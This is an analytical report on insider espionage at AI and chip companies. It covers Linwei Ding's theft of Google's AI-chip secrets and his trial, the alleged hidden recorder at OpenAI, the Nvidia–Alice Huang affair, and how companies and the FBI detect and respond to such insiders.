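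A company can fill much of the gap through its employment contracts. It can reasonably ask employees about any other job, paid consulting, directorship, university appointment or research grant, and any stake in a business in the same field. It can also ask whether they have applied for government talent or start-up funding, or signed any agreement that gives someone else rights over their work or requires them to keep the agreement secret. The questions should go to everyone and cover every country, so that an employee with a part-time post at Stanford fills in the same form as one with a post at Tsinghua. The company would learn little about conflicts of interest by asking about ancestry, relatives abroad or political opinions, and could face a discrimination claim if it did.

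A company should require employees to disclose a talent-plan offer before they accept it. Once an employee has signed a contract with a secrecy clause, she can't answer the company's questions about the plan honestly without breaking that contract.

Disclosure rules help in two ways, although Romney was right to object that people determined to steal technology won't disclose their plans. First, many employees have no such plans and may not realize that a summer professorship conflicts with their job until someone asks. Second, if an employee lies on the form, the company can dismiss her for the lie without proving that she is a spy. The company can check answers against university websites, patent filings and company registers, although Chinese institutions have advertised their recruits less since 2018.

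None of this works if people who answer honestly lose their careers. The company should approve harmless appointments quickly and explain its refusals. If an employee wants to accept an offer in Shanghai, the company can end her access to sensitive work, remind her in writing what she may not take with her, and let her leave. California, where many AI companies are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor.

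## Linwei Ding at Google: company detection and FBI investigation

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, could have left in 2022 to work for a startup in Beijing, and California law would have done little to stop him. Instead he stayed for another year and a half, copying confidential files on Google's AI supercomputers and looking for investors in China. Google told the FBI about Ding, whereas in the Twitter and GE Aviation cases the FBI had told the company about its employee.

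### Two careers at once

Ding was born in China, earned a master's degree in California and worked for two chip companies before he started at Google on 13 May 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he had signed an agreement to keep Google's secrets and not do competing work. He wrote software that helped graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most companies use for AI, run efficiently in Google's data centers. The job gave him legitimate access to documents about those data centers and about tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google designs itself.

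The Wire China, a business news site with the fullest account of the trial evidence, describes no approach by an intelligence officer. Ding began messaging a recruiter, Julian Li, on WeChat in August 2020. Li put him in touch with six Chinese companies, without much success. One thought he lacked experience in GPU research, and another worried that people used to Google's in-house systems might not adapt elsewhere. An FBI squad watching Chinese spies would have had no reason to notice these contacts.

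In spring 2022 Li introduced Ding to Yuan Ye, the chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, who wanted a chief technology officer. Ding and Yuan spoke in May, and on 21 May Ding first uploaded Google files. In June Yuan offered him the post at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month, plus a bonus and shares, and Ding accepted.

That August, Yuan suggested that Ding tell Rongshu's engineers about Google's internal document library, and asked whether it was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that a person's knowledge no longer was once they had left the job. He was only partly right, because memorized information can still be a trade secret. His reply made it hard for him to argue later that he hadn't known the documents were proprietary.

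He was in China from 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023 and met investors for Rongshu there. He resigned from Rongshu in late April. On 30 May he applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing startup incubator, for his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to sell software that makes thousands of AI chips work together. Prosecutors said he listed as a reference a Google vice president who had never met him, with an e-mail address that Ding had created. They said he also downloaded a voice changer the day before MiraclePlus was due to call the supposed vice president. It is unclear whether the call took place, but MiraclePlus accepted him and later took 7 percent of Zhisuan for its investment.

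On 24 November 2023 Ding, as Zhisuan's chief executive, presented the company to investors in Beijing. On one slide he claimed that fewer than ten people in the world, himself included, could build such a large computing platform. On another he proposed to replicate Google's platform, upgrade it and adapt it to Chinese conditions. He did not tell Google about either company.

### How the copying escaped notice

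Ding copied text and screenshots from confidential documents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google account. He did this with 129 files on the first day. In all, he uploaded 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, and prosecutors said 105 of the documents contained trade secrets, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*.

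Google had software to catch such transfers. Matt Linton, a member of its security team, testified that the software looked for contextual information, such as a document's author and the internal folder it came from, and that copying through Notes removed that information. Google's size also made detection harder. Its software for tracking uploads and downloads recorded six million events a day, so a rule that flagged only one in 10,000 would have produced 600 alerts daily.

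This explains how Google could miss one file, but it is a weaker excuse for missing more than a thousand. Many of the file names matched internal code names for Google's most advanced AI chips. A filter for those names, or a count of the files each employee sent to a personal account, would have had a good chance of catching Ding without anyone reading the contents.

According to the indictment, Google automatically limited network access for employees who traveled to China. Its "Impossible Location Signal" also alerted the security team when an employee's badge and network address showed different locations. Before a trip to China in late 2023, Ding gave his badge to his intern and asked her to scan it from time to time. She did so on 4, 6 and 8 December, and Google failed to notice that his laptop was in China.

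The intern testified that Ding hadn't told her he was raising money for a startup. She also said it was not uncommon for employees to scan one another's badges after Google introduced a return-to-office policy in 2023. By getting around the attendance rule this way, staff had made the badge records less reliable for security and made Ding's request seem normal.

### A closed case and an outside tip

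Google noticed one batch of uploads, 66 files that Ding sent from China to a second personal account on about 2 December 2023. Some contained information about Google employees, and the security team wondered whether he was planning to leave and poach colleagues.

On 8 December Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator at Google, called Ding by video at 9 a.m. California time, which was 1 a.m. in China. Fuller later testified that the room was very dark and that he had the impression Ding wasn't in the office. Ding said he had saved the files as evidence of his work, had no other job and wasn't looking for one. He signed a statement that he had deleted all the Google material he held, and Fuller closed the case.

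Fuller could have compared his impression with the badge records, which showed Ding in the office that day. He could also have searched the company's logs for Ding's past uploads, which investigators found there three weeks later, almost as soon as they looked. When an employer catches one odd transfer, it makes sense to check the employee's earlier ones before accepting his explanation.

Ding booked a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January 2024, returned to California in late December and resigned by e-mail on 26 December. Late on 28 December, an unknown person outside Google told the company about his presentation in Beijing. MiraclePlus had published an article about the event, with Ding's name and biography, the day after it took place, so the tip could have come from anyone who followed Chinese startups, and Google could have found the article without a tip.

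Neither the indictment nor The Wire China's account mentions any government warning to Google. The case also did not involve fake consultancies or foreign intelligence officers, the usual subjects of FBI briefings. A briefing might still have helped if it had persuaded the intern to report the badge request.

Google suspended Ding's network access within about an hour of the tip. The next morning he entered the campus on a guest badge, tried repeatedly to log in, and deleted thousands of PDF files from his laptop. Google locked the machine half an hour later. Investigators found the copying from 2022 and 2023 in his upload history, and camera footage showed the intern scanning Ding's badge. On 4 January security staff collected his laptop and phone from his home. Google referred the case to the FBI on 5 January, and agents arrived at his house at six the next morning.

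| Interval | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First upload until Google noticed any upload | 21 May 2022 to early December 2023 | More than 18 months |
| End of the main uploads until Google found them | 2 May to 29 December 2023 | Almost 8 months |
| Ding's call with Fuller until the outside tip | 8 to 28 December 2023 | 20 days |
| Discovery of the main uploads until referral to the FBI | 29 December 2023 to 5 January 2024 | 7 days |
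| Referral until the first search | 5 to 6 January 2024 | Less than a day |

Ding might have fled in the week before Google's referral, since he knew the company had cut off his access and he was free to leave the country. Twitter's engineer had fled within a day of his confrontation with the company, but Ding kept to his original booking. The FBI learned of the flight only after the referral, had to hurry to get a warrant, and reached Ding about a day before he was due to leave.

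Agents took Ding's passport and electronic devices. He had downloaded the stolen files to his personal computer in December, so the search may have stopped him from taking them abroad. A second warrant, on 13 January, let the FBI search his two personal accounts, where it found the files. Google contributed the logs, the camera footage and the witnesses who could explain the technology, but it had no power to search his house or keep him in the country.

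### The interview in the police car

More than a dozen armed officers took part in the first search. They broke down the door, handcuffed Ding at gunpoint and put him in a police car, where they took off the handcuffs and told him he wasn't under arrest. Agents questioned him there for over three hours. They never gave him the Miranda warning, which tells a suspect that he may stay silent and have a lawyer.

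Police must give that warning before they question someone in custody. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled before the trial that Ding had been in custody, according to Courthouse News' *Jury won't hear statements given to officers*. Agents had separated him from his family, confronted him with evidence of his guilt, and told him he was "free", but not that he could end the interview or leave. The judge barred Ding's statements from the trial. He allowed the passwords Ding had given the agents, along with the evidence from his devices, because knowing a password didn't amount to admitting a theft.

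The ruling probably did the prosecution little harm. Ding had said in the car that he took the notes only for his career. This statement would have fitted the charge of trade secret theft, but it would also have helped his lawyers argue that he wasn't trying to help the Chinese state.

### The trial and the verdict

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade secret theft. In February 2025 they expanded this to 14 counts by dividing the secrets into seven categories and charging each as both trade secret theft and economic espionage.

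Ding's lawyers told the jury that he might have been a bad employee but that this wasn't a crime. They pointed out that prosecutors had no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone, or even opened them after uploading them. They also questioned whether Google had kept the information secret. More than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents, some had no confidentiality notice, and some of the information was already in patents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). This was a serious argument because the law requires reasonable steps to protect a trade secret. Giving most of a company's staff access to a document makes its theft harder to detect and prosecute.

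Prosecutors responded that Ding uploaded more Google documents when potential investors in China asked for more technical detail. Prosecution experts testified that the files would have let him skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google over ten years. A defense expert found it very implausible that anyone could rebuild the system from the files.

On 29 January 2026, the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts after deliberating for less than three hours. In the U.S. Department of Justice press release *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Roman Rozhavsky of the FBI called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. The release also praised Google as a partner.

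### The acquittal on economic espionage

Most of the evidence linking Ding to the Chinese state dates from the last months of 2023. He met Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, and reported that it would invest 10 million yuan alongside other investors. He visited a government industrial zone in Chongqing and signed an agreement with a university institute to apply jointly for research projects. One of his presentations cited national AI policies, and another listed Sugon, a state-owned supercomputer maker, as a prospective customer of Zhisuan. In December he applied to a talent-recruitment plan in Shanghai, promising to help China match the international level in computing infrastructure.

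Before the trial, Ding's lawyers had asked Chhabria to dismiss the economic espionage charges. He refused, holding that a foreign government need not have sponsored the theft or received the secrets, and that the intended benefit could be strategic or reputational, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets*. But he already thought it "dubious" that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese state rather than himself. At a hearing in April 2025, he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

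After the verdict, the dispute was over Ding's state of mind when he uploaded the trade secrets, between May 2022 and April 2023. Prosecutors had to show that he intended or knew at the time that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. They argued that jurors could infer this from what he did later, since he might have had the plan from the start. At the hearing in May 2026, Chhabria called that inference "too great a leap".

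Prosecutors also argued that Ding had stolen the secrets again in December 2023, when he downloaded them from his account to his personal computer. He was openly seeking state partners by then, so this theft would have coincided with that search. Chhabria doubted that anyone could steal the same information twice by moving it to another device. He also told prosecutors they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

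On 29 June, Judge Chhabria upheld the seven convictions for trade secret theft, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). On 20 August, he acquitted Ding of all seven counts of economic espionage. He wrote that none of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to be affiliated with the government, and that nothing showed Ding intended to give the secrets to an official. By late 2023, he found, Ding had only developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Chhabria called it a rare case of a jury convicting without sufficient evidence on one element of the crime (Miller, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, 2026).

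His point about timing is hard to rebut. His remark about money is more debatable, because a company that sells a supercomputer to a government normally knows the government will benefit, and the law covers knowledge as well as intent. But that argument helps prosecutors only if the defendant had the government in mind as a customer when he took the secrets.

Ding's lack of organization also helped him. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling his conduct "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, by the lawyers Adams and Brown (2026), concludes that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof that he meant to benefit a foreign government. An engineer who copies files first and looks for a buyer later may therefore be guilty only of trade secret theft, even if the buyer turns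 out to be a state.

Even an obvious state link doesn't guarantee a conviction. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. The US attorney's office that brought that case also prosecuted Ding.

### Sentence, appeals and sanctions

Each count of trade secret theft carried up to ten years in prison. According to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026), Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one year minus one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports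 $25,000.

The defense had asked for three months of home confinement. It argued that Google had lost nothing, that prosecutors couldn't show Ding intended to cause financial harm, and that he had never used the documents to build a product, as MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reports. The Chinese officer in the GE case got 20 years, although he never received a real secret. Another Bay Area engineer, Chenguang Gong, got 46 months for a single count of trade secret theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. He had transferred more than 3,600 files from his employer, and the stolen technology included systems that the U.S. government uses to detect missile launches.

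Ding is appealing his conviction. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that prosecutors could appeal the acquittal, but the Justice Department did not say at the time whether it would. If the department appealed and won, the appeals court could restore the jury's verdict without a new trial.

The government also used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which covers foreign parties that engage in or benefit from significant theft of US trade secrets and requires no proof of benefit to a foreign state. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment entities connected with MiraclePlus under the act, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions bar Americans from buying significant amounts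 of the five entities' shares or debt. The department said it had acted after investigations by the FBI and the Justice Department. Sanctioning MiraclePlus was awkward because prosecutors had told the jury that Ding deceived it with a fake reference.

Going to the FBI had drawbacks for Google. Its security staff had to explain their failures in open court, and the defense revealed how many employees could read its confidential documents. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official, called Google's work on insider threats "horrific". After the trial, a Google vice president said the verdict sent a clear message that stealing trade secrets has serious consequences. Seven months later, Ding was sentenced to less than a year. Another company might reasonably wonder whether a prosecution is worth the trouble, but Google's referral had already stopped Ding from boarding his flight,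 which was more urgent.

### Other ways of catching an insider

Ding's notes and PDF files looked like ordinary work, unlike the encrypted files that led GE's security staff to notice an engineer there. US intelligence could detect Twitter's engineer through his Saudi contact, but Ding's early contacts were with a recruiter and a private startup, so only Google was in a position to notice him copying files.

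Neither method would catch every insider. A former OpenAI engineer is accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*, and a log of uploads wouldn't have shown that.

A company can also sue without involving the FBI, as xAI has done against a former engineer. A civil suit has a lower standard of proof than a criminal case, and the company doesn't have to show any link to a foreign state. It can ask a judge to order the engineer to return the files and stop using them. A suit works best against someone who stays in the United States and has money or a career to lose there. Ding had a one-way ticket to Beijing, where an order from a California court would have been very hard to enforce.

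## The recording device at OpenAI

The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, on 9 October 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room that the company's leaders used. He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia, his home country, for a flight three days after the arrest. He has pleaded not guilty. Most of the public information comes from prosecutors and OpenAI, and no jury has heard it yet.

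### The allegations

Alfozan, 35, became a legal resident of the United States in September 2020. He had worked at Meta, according to the LinkedIn profile cited in *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (Combs, 2026). OpenAI hired him in July 2025, and Law360 describes him as an engineer on a product team.

*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) gives the fullest account of the FBI agent's affidavit. According to the affidavit, Alfozan first asked one of OpenAI's internal AI assistants which meeting rooms held six or more people and where the company usually met external partners. About six weeks later, between 24 and 30 September, someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to design a continuous audio recorder. The user asked for live listening, an encrypted memory card and a USB connection that drew only power, and later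 for a second, speech-triggered unit and then a third. The FBI connects the account to Alfozan through shared identifiers and internet addresses. Prosecutors have not charged his wife.

On 30 September OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI concluded that the recorder had been there since about 28 September. The room had no camera at the time, but cameras elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan nearby on ten days that month. On the 28th he was there for more than four hours.

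The device, which OpenAI called "sophisticated", was a thumb-sized circuit board from a Shenzhen company, with a microphone and a memory card slot. If the affidavit is right, a chatbot helped with the rest of the build, so a spy would no longer need a technical service's help to make something similar.

### From discovery to arrest

Staff had found the recorder but didn't know who had hidden it. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* that the company asked its own AI models to identify the device. It also copied the memory card, but nobody could recover or decrypt any of the files, so the company couldn't tell what, if anything, the device had recorded.

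It is unclear exactly when OpenAI called the FBI, but Gioino writes that the discovery led the two to cooperate. By 5 October there was a camera in the room, and at about 1:20 that afternoon it filmed Alfozan looking behind the television. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* says in a caption that this footage shows him planting the recorder, but staff had found it five days earlier.

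The same day, Alfozan left a bag in a printer room. OpenAI's security staff searched it, found his wallet and identity card with a second, similar board, and kept the board. He told the company that he had lost the bag, and collected it from lost and found around noon on 6 October. He then wrote to report that someone had stolen a credit card, about $500 in cash, headphones, sunglasses and a power bank, but he didn't list a recording board.

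So Alfozan could still enter the building at least six days after the discovery. One news report suggests that OpenAI fired him before the arrest, but the Justice Department still called him an employee on 13 October.

The best evidence came from waiting. On 30 September the company could show only that he had often been near the room, which could also be true of an innocent person. The footage and the second board connected him to the device itself. Investigators can wait in the same way with any recorder that stores sound on a card, because somebody has to come back for the card.

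Waiting was also risky because the chatbot prompts had mentioned a third unit. OpenAI could have moved its confidential meetings elsewhere, although it hasn't said whether it did. Keeping the second board was risky too, because Alfozan might have noticed it was missing and left early. If the other things really had disappeared, he may have blamed a thief.

The OpenAI case went much better than the Twitter case, in which the engineer fled after the company confronted him. OpenAI and the FBI seem to have agreed to watch first, and agents made the arrest before the suspect's flight. The company had also found the evidence itself, which helped because no intelligence source needed protecting.

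If the security staff searched the bag at the FBI's request, Alfozan's lawyers would have grounds to challenge the use of the second board as evidence. Companies working with the FBI should record who decided on each search and why.

### What the FBI added

OpenAI had its camera footage, the logs of its internal assistant, the two boards, and people who could explain what was secret. It had no right to search Alfozan's home computer or read his private messages, and it couldn't stop him from boarding a plane.

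Prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on the home computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), a summary of CNBC's reporting. Many involve possible trade secrets. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) adds that at least one meeting included representatives of a foreign government. Investigators also found AI-generated transcripts of some recordings, which they say Alfozan had sorted by date and content.

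If those dates are right, the recording started well before 28 September, when the device was installed behind the television. In that case, Alfozan must have had another way of recording, which OpenAI missed for weeks. After the arrest, the company said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That is reassuring, but a recording of an executive explaining next year's research plan can reveal a good deal even if no files are taken.

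### Securing a meeting room

OpenAI's leaders met in the room and briefed government officials and business partners there. Only executives and their assistants could reserve it, but the booking system did not keep other people out. The Justice Department says Alfozan had no authority to enter, yet the camera filmed him inside in the middle of a working day. A lock that opened only for people with a reservation, and for a few cleaners and technicians, would have made his visits harder and left a record of them.

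The recorder drew its power from the television, so it didn't need a battery. According to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026), it was also rigged so that it wouldn't show up in the television's settings. Companies can guard against such devices cheaply by covering or disabling spare USB ports and having someone look behind the furniture before important meetings. Radio-signal detectors are less reliable here, because a recorder that only saves to a card may not transmit.

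A permanent camera in the room would have caught whoever installed the device. But it would also record confidential meetings, including whatever is on the whiteboard, and a thief could steal the footage instead. A camera outside the room, pointed at the door, avoids most of this problem.

The internal assistant is harder to fix. Engineers ask about meeting rooms all the time, so an alert for every such question would be useless. Gioino asked OpenAI whether Alfozan's questions had triggered any warning before staff found the recorder, and the company had not replied when her article appeared. Instead of relying on alerts, a company could limit the assistant's answers, since a product engineer looking for a free room rarely needs to know where the leadership meets outsiders.

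Governments ban phones and other personal electronics from rooms used for the most sensitive classified discussions. No such rule covers an AI company's unclassified research. Few companies would want a ban throughout their offices, but a ban in one or two rooms would be a modest inconvenience.

### The Saudi contacts

In October prosecutors asked the court to keep Alfozan in jail until his trial. According to ABC News, prosecutors wrote in their memo that he exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026, most recently on 5 October, the day the camera filmed him. The royal, whom prosecutors haven't identified, wanted him to join a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. "Saudi needs you more then the US!" the royal wrote in May, and Alfozan answered "100". Asked when he would leave OpenAI, he said he would wait until his stock vested. Investigators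 also found a note called "Riyadh tasks", last edited on 13 September, about finding an apartment, a job for his wife and a Saudi passport for their son.

After the engineer's arrest, his wife and infant son flew to Saudi Arabia in business class, on tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official bought, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover his entire bail. In a later motion, prosecutors said he had also been in touch with the Saudi communications ministry. Bot Mutiny reports that he was a venture partner in a Saudi investment firm that also lists a prince as a partner. The prince is not accused of anything.

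This is strong evidence that Alfozan planned to go home and that Saudi officials wanted to help him, but much weaker evidence that anyone in Riyadh asked for the recordings. The messages read like recruitment for a job, and someone running a spy inside OpenAI would have had a reason to keep him there. He was about to start parental leave, which could explain the flight, though he had no return ticket. A government may help a citizen arrested abroad whatever he has done.

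There are other possible motives. An engineer about to join a rival AI project might collect his employer's plans to impress his new colleagues, and an investor might want to know what OpenAI would do next. No evidence of state involvement has emerged like the payments and the Saudi official's notes in the Twitter case. A message asking for a recording, or proof that he had sent one to an official, would strengthen the case for state involvement.

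### Why prosecutors began with interception

Alfozan faces a single charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. The charge falls under the federal Wiretap Act and carries up to five years in prison. When prosecutors filed the complaint, it was still unknown whether the recorder behind the television had captured a conversation. They don't have to show that it did, because an attempt is enough. They also don't have to prove that anyone discussed a trade secret, or who would have benefited. Federal law generally lets people record conversations they take part in, so it matters that prosecutors say Alfozan didn't attend the meetings he is accused of trying to record.

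To prove that he had stolen trade secrets, committed economic espionage or acted as an unregistered Saudi agent, prosecutors would have needed evidence of whom he meant to benefit or whom he was working for. In December they still said that what he intended to do with the audio files "remains under investigation", according to IANS.

Agents also had little time to build a larger case because his flight was three days away. Prosecutors can add charges later, as they did against the Google engineer Linwei Ding. They also had reason to be cautious, because seven weeks earlier a judge in the same district had acquitted Ding of economic espionage after finding too little proof that he meant to benefit China.

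Officials were less cautious in public. In the release announcing the arrest, FBI director Kash Patel called protecting such technology one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, spoke of "foreign threats" and praised the creation of the Super Intelligence Force, a new government body. The headline identified Alfozan by his nationality, although the charge did not depend on it. Other Saudi engineers in Silicon Valley could reasonably conclude that officials had already decided this was a case of foreign espionage.

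### The dispute over bail

The narrow charge made it harder to keep Alfozan in jail. On 19 October Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered him held as a flight risk. Tse was troubled by the consulate's offer, which he compared to a blank check, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

In November, Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, asked again, writing that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that his client was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. The admission helps the defense, but it doesn't mean that prosecutors have no evidence. Prosecutors replied that Rizk was assuming, without support, that their investigation was over.

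On 24 November Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) quotes Tse as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." Alfozan was to pay $500,000, and three longtime friends would guarantee the rest. He has to wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California.

Prosecutors asked the court the next day to revoke the release, arguing that he had as much reason to leave as he did in October. His lawyer says he has followed every condition. The court was due to hear the request on 3 December. Prosecutors had said in October that "additional serious charges" were possible, but at the start of December he still faced only the interception count. Jury selection is scheduled for 20 January 2027.

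## Personal approaches to executives and staff, and the Nvidia affair

Alfozan is accused of eavesdropping on OpenAI's leaders with a hidden recorder. A foreign intelligence service can also get close to a company's leaders and staff in person, through friendship, romance or threats. Most of this happens outside the office, so the company's security department may see none of it, and a government warning may be the only one the target gets. For months, US officials reportedly discussed a suspected approach to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia. Huang says the government never warned him.

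### Briefing one person

A defensive briefing for an executive is typically a private meeting with FBI agents, who may tell him which acquaintance worries them. They normally leave out classified information if he has no clearance. They may ask him to end the contact or to report what happens next, and to keep the conversation confidential. Curlee (2026), a commentator on the Nvidia case, describes a fuller response, in which the FBI interviews the person at once, takes their devices and assesses the damage.

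The FBI may also decide against a briefing even when it takes the threat seriously. In 2016 Bill Priestap, then head of its Counterintelligence Division, considered warning Donald Trump's presidential campaign about Russian attempts to reach people in it, but decided against it. He later told the Justice Department's inspector general that a warning would probably have led anyone working with the Russians to change tactics or cover their tracks. Briefing an executive about a friend who is under suspicion carries a similar risk, because the executive may ask the friend whether the suspicion is true.

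Several briefings for US politicians have become public, and the useful ones identified a specific person. Around 2013 the FBI told Senator Dianne Feinstein it was concerned that Chinese intelligence was seeking information from a member of her California staff, and he left her office. Around 2015 it warned Representative Eric Swalwell about Christine Fang, a suspected Chinese operative who had helped raise money for his 2014 campaign. According to Axios, which revealed the case in 2020, he cut off contact immediately. Fang left the country in 2015 without facing charges.

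In August 2020, the FBI warned Senator Ron Johnson that he was a target of Russian disinformation. Johnson said the agents offered only a general warning when he asked for evidence, and he called the briefing useless. He was leading a politically charged investigation at the time and had his own reasons to dismiss the warning. Still, an executive told only that China is interested in his company can't do much with that information either.

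### Briefing executives in groups

Officials reach more executives by briefing them together. From late 2018, US intelligence officials and members of the Senate Intelligence Committee held classified sessions on China for technology companies, investors and universities. William Evanina, who then ran the US counterintelligence center, took part. According to his Federalist Society biography, he made private-sector executives aware of threats to supply chains and economic security.

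In October 2023 the heads of the Five Eyes countries' domestic security services, including the FBI and MI5, met Silicon Valley executives at Stanford University. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *National Counterintelligence and Security Center* page calls the summit unprecedented. The chiefs spoke partly in public, which let them reach people who would never be invited to a classified session. The five countries followed up with written advice for startups.

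These efforts don't seem to have satisfied many people who know the subject. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). In November, DiMolfetta reported that military investigators say they are helping companies guard against spies, while some executives find the help one-sided (*Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage*, 2026).

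### What is known about the Nvidia affair

Alice Huang, who is not related to Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, is a Chinese citizen and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud computing company that bought Nvidia's chips. Beijing recruited her to collect intelligence on Jensen Huang, according to a New York Times report cited in Deccan Chronicle's *Who is Alice Huang, Chinese Executive Accused of Spying on Nvidia CEO?* (2026). Frank Figliuzzi, a former head of FBI counterintelligence, writes in *The Nvidia Honeypot* (2026) that intelligence agencies concluded she was an asset of the Ministry of State Security, the service that had targeted GE Aviation.

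The reports rely on unnamed officials, and the evidence behind the conclusion is not public. Prosecutors have not charged her. IANS reports that China's Foreign Ministry called the allegation "purely unsubstantiated". One source told The Business Times (*Alleged Chinese spy at centre of Nvidia firestorm is in Beijing*, 2026) that she was living in Beijing with the knowledge of security officials. They could have been protecting an agent or monitoring someone at the center of an international scandal.

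In November 2026 Jensen Huang admitted that he had been unfaithful to his wife and apologized to his family and Nvidia's shareholders. He told House committee leaders in writing that he did not believe Alice Huang was a spy. He may well be sincere, but his belief is weak evidence that she wasn't one, because a competent agent would have made sure he trusted her.

Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation. By 17 November, three House chairmen were calling Jensen Huang the company's former chief executive in the House Select Committee on China's *Jensen Huang and NVIDIA Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026). Trump pressed the company to reinstate him, and Huang was back in charge by 25 November, less than three weeks after the board's inquiry began. Mollman and Feldman report in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) that Trump called Huang twice during his absence. Vice President JD Vance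 also offered to have administration officials reassure the board about Huang's return. A board still investigating its chief executive can hardly treat such an offer as neutral advice.

Much of the congressional testimony concerned smuggling. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and officials suspect that Megaspeed helped get around the rules. ChinaTechNews' *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the government has since blacklisted the company. On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. In his prepared statement, published in CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, he denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold chips to companies that diverted them.

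If she was a spy, she may have wanted Huang's influence more than his secrets. House investigators asked Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, whether Huang had wanted him to talk to the US government about Megaspeed as a favor to her. Teter answered that one "must consider the possibility", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). The committee's Republican majority chose the excerpts from nine hours of testimony, so they may not be representative. Even so, a chief executive can have his top lawyer call an undersecretary, which an engineer could not do.

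### Did anyone warn Nvidia?

In the opening statement for his House interview on 1 December, Huang says the government never warned him about her, according to Raw Story's *Trump hung out to dry by embattled tech CEO* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. Curlee adds that Huang said the FBI had never questioned him, and that Nvidia, not the FBI, still had his phone and laptop. Whether officials warned anyone else at the company is not public. Paoletto reports in *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang* (2026) that Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, believed Teter had been "truthfully not aware" of the affair.

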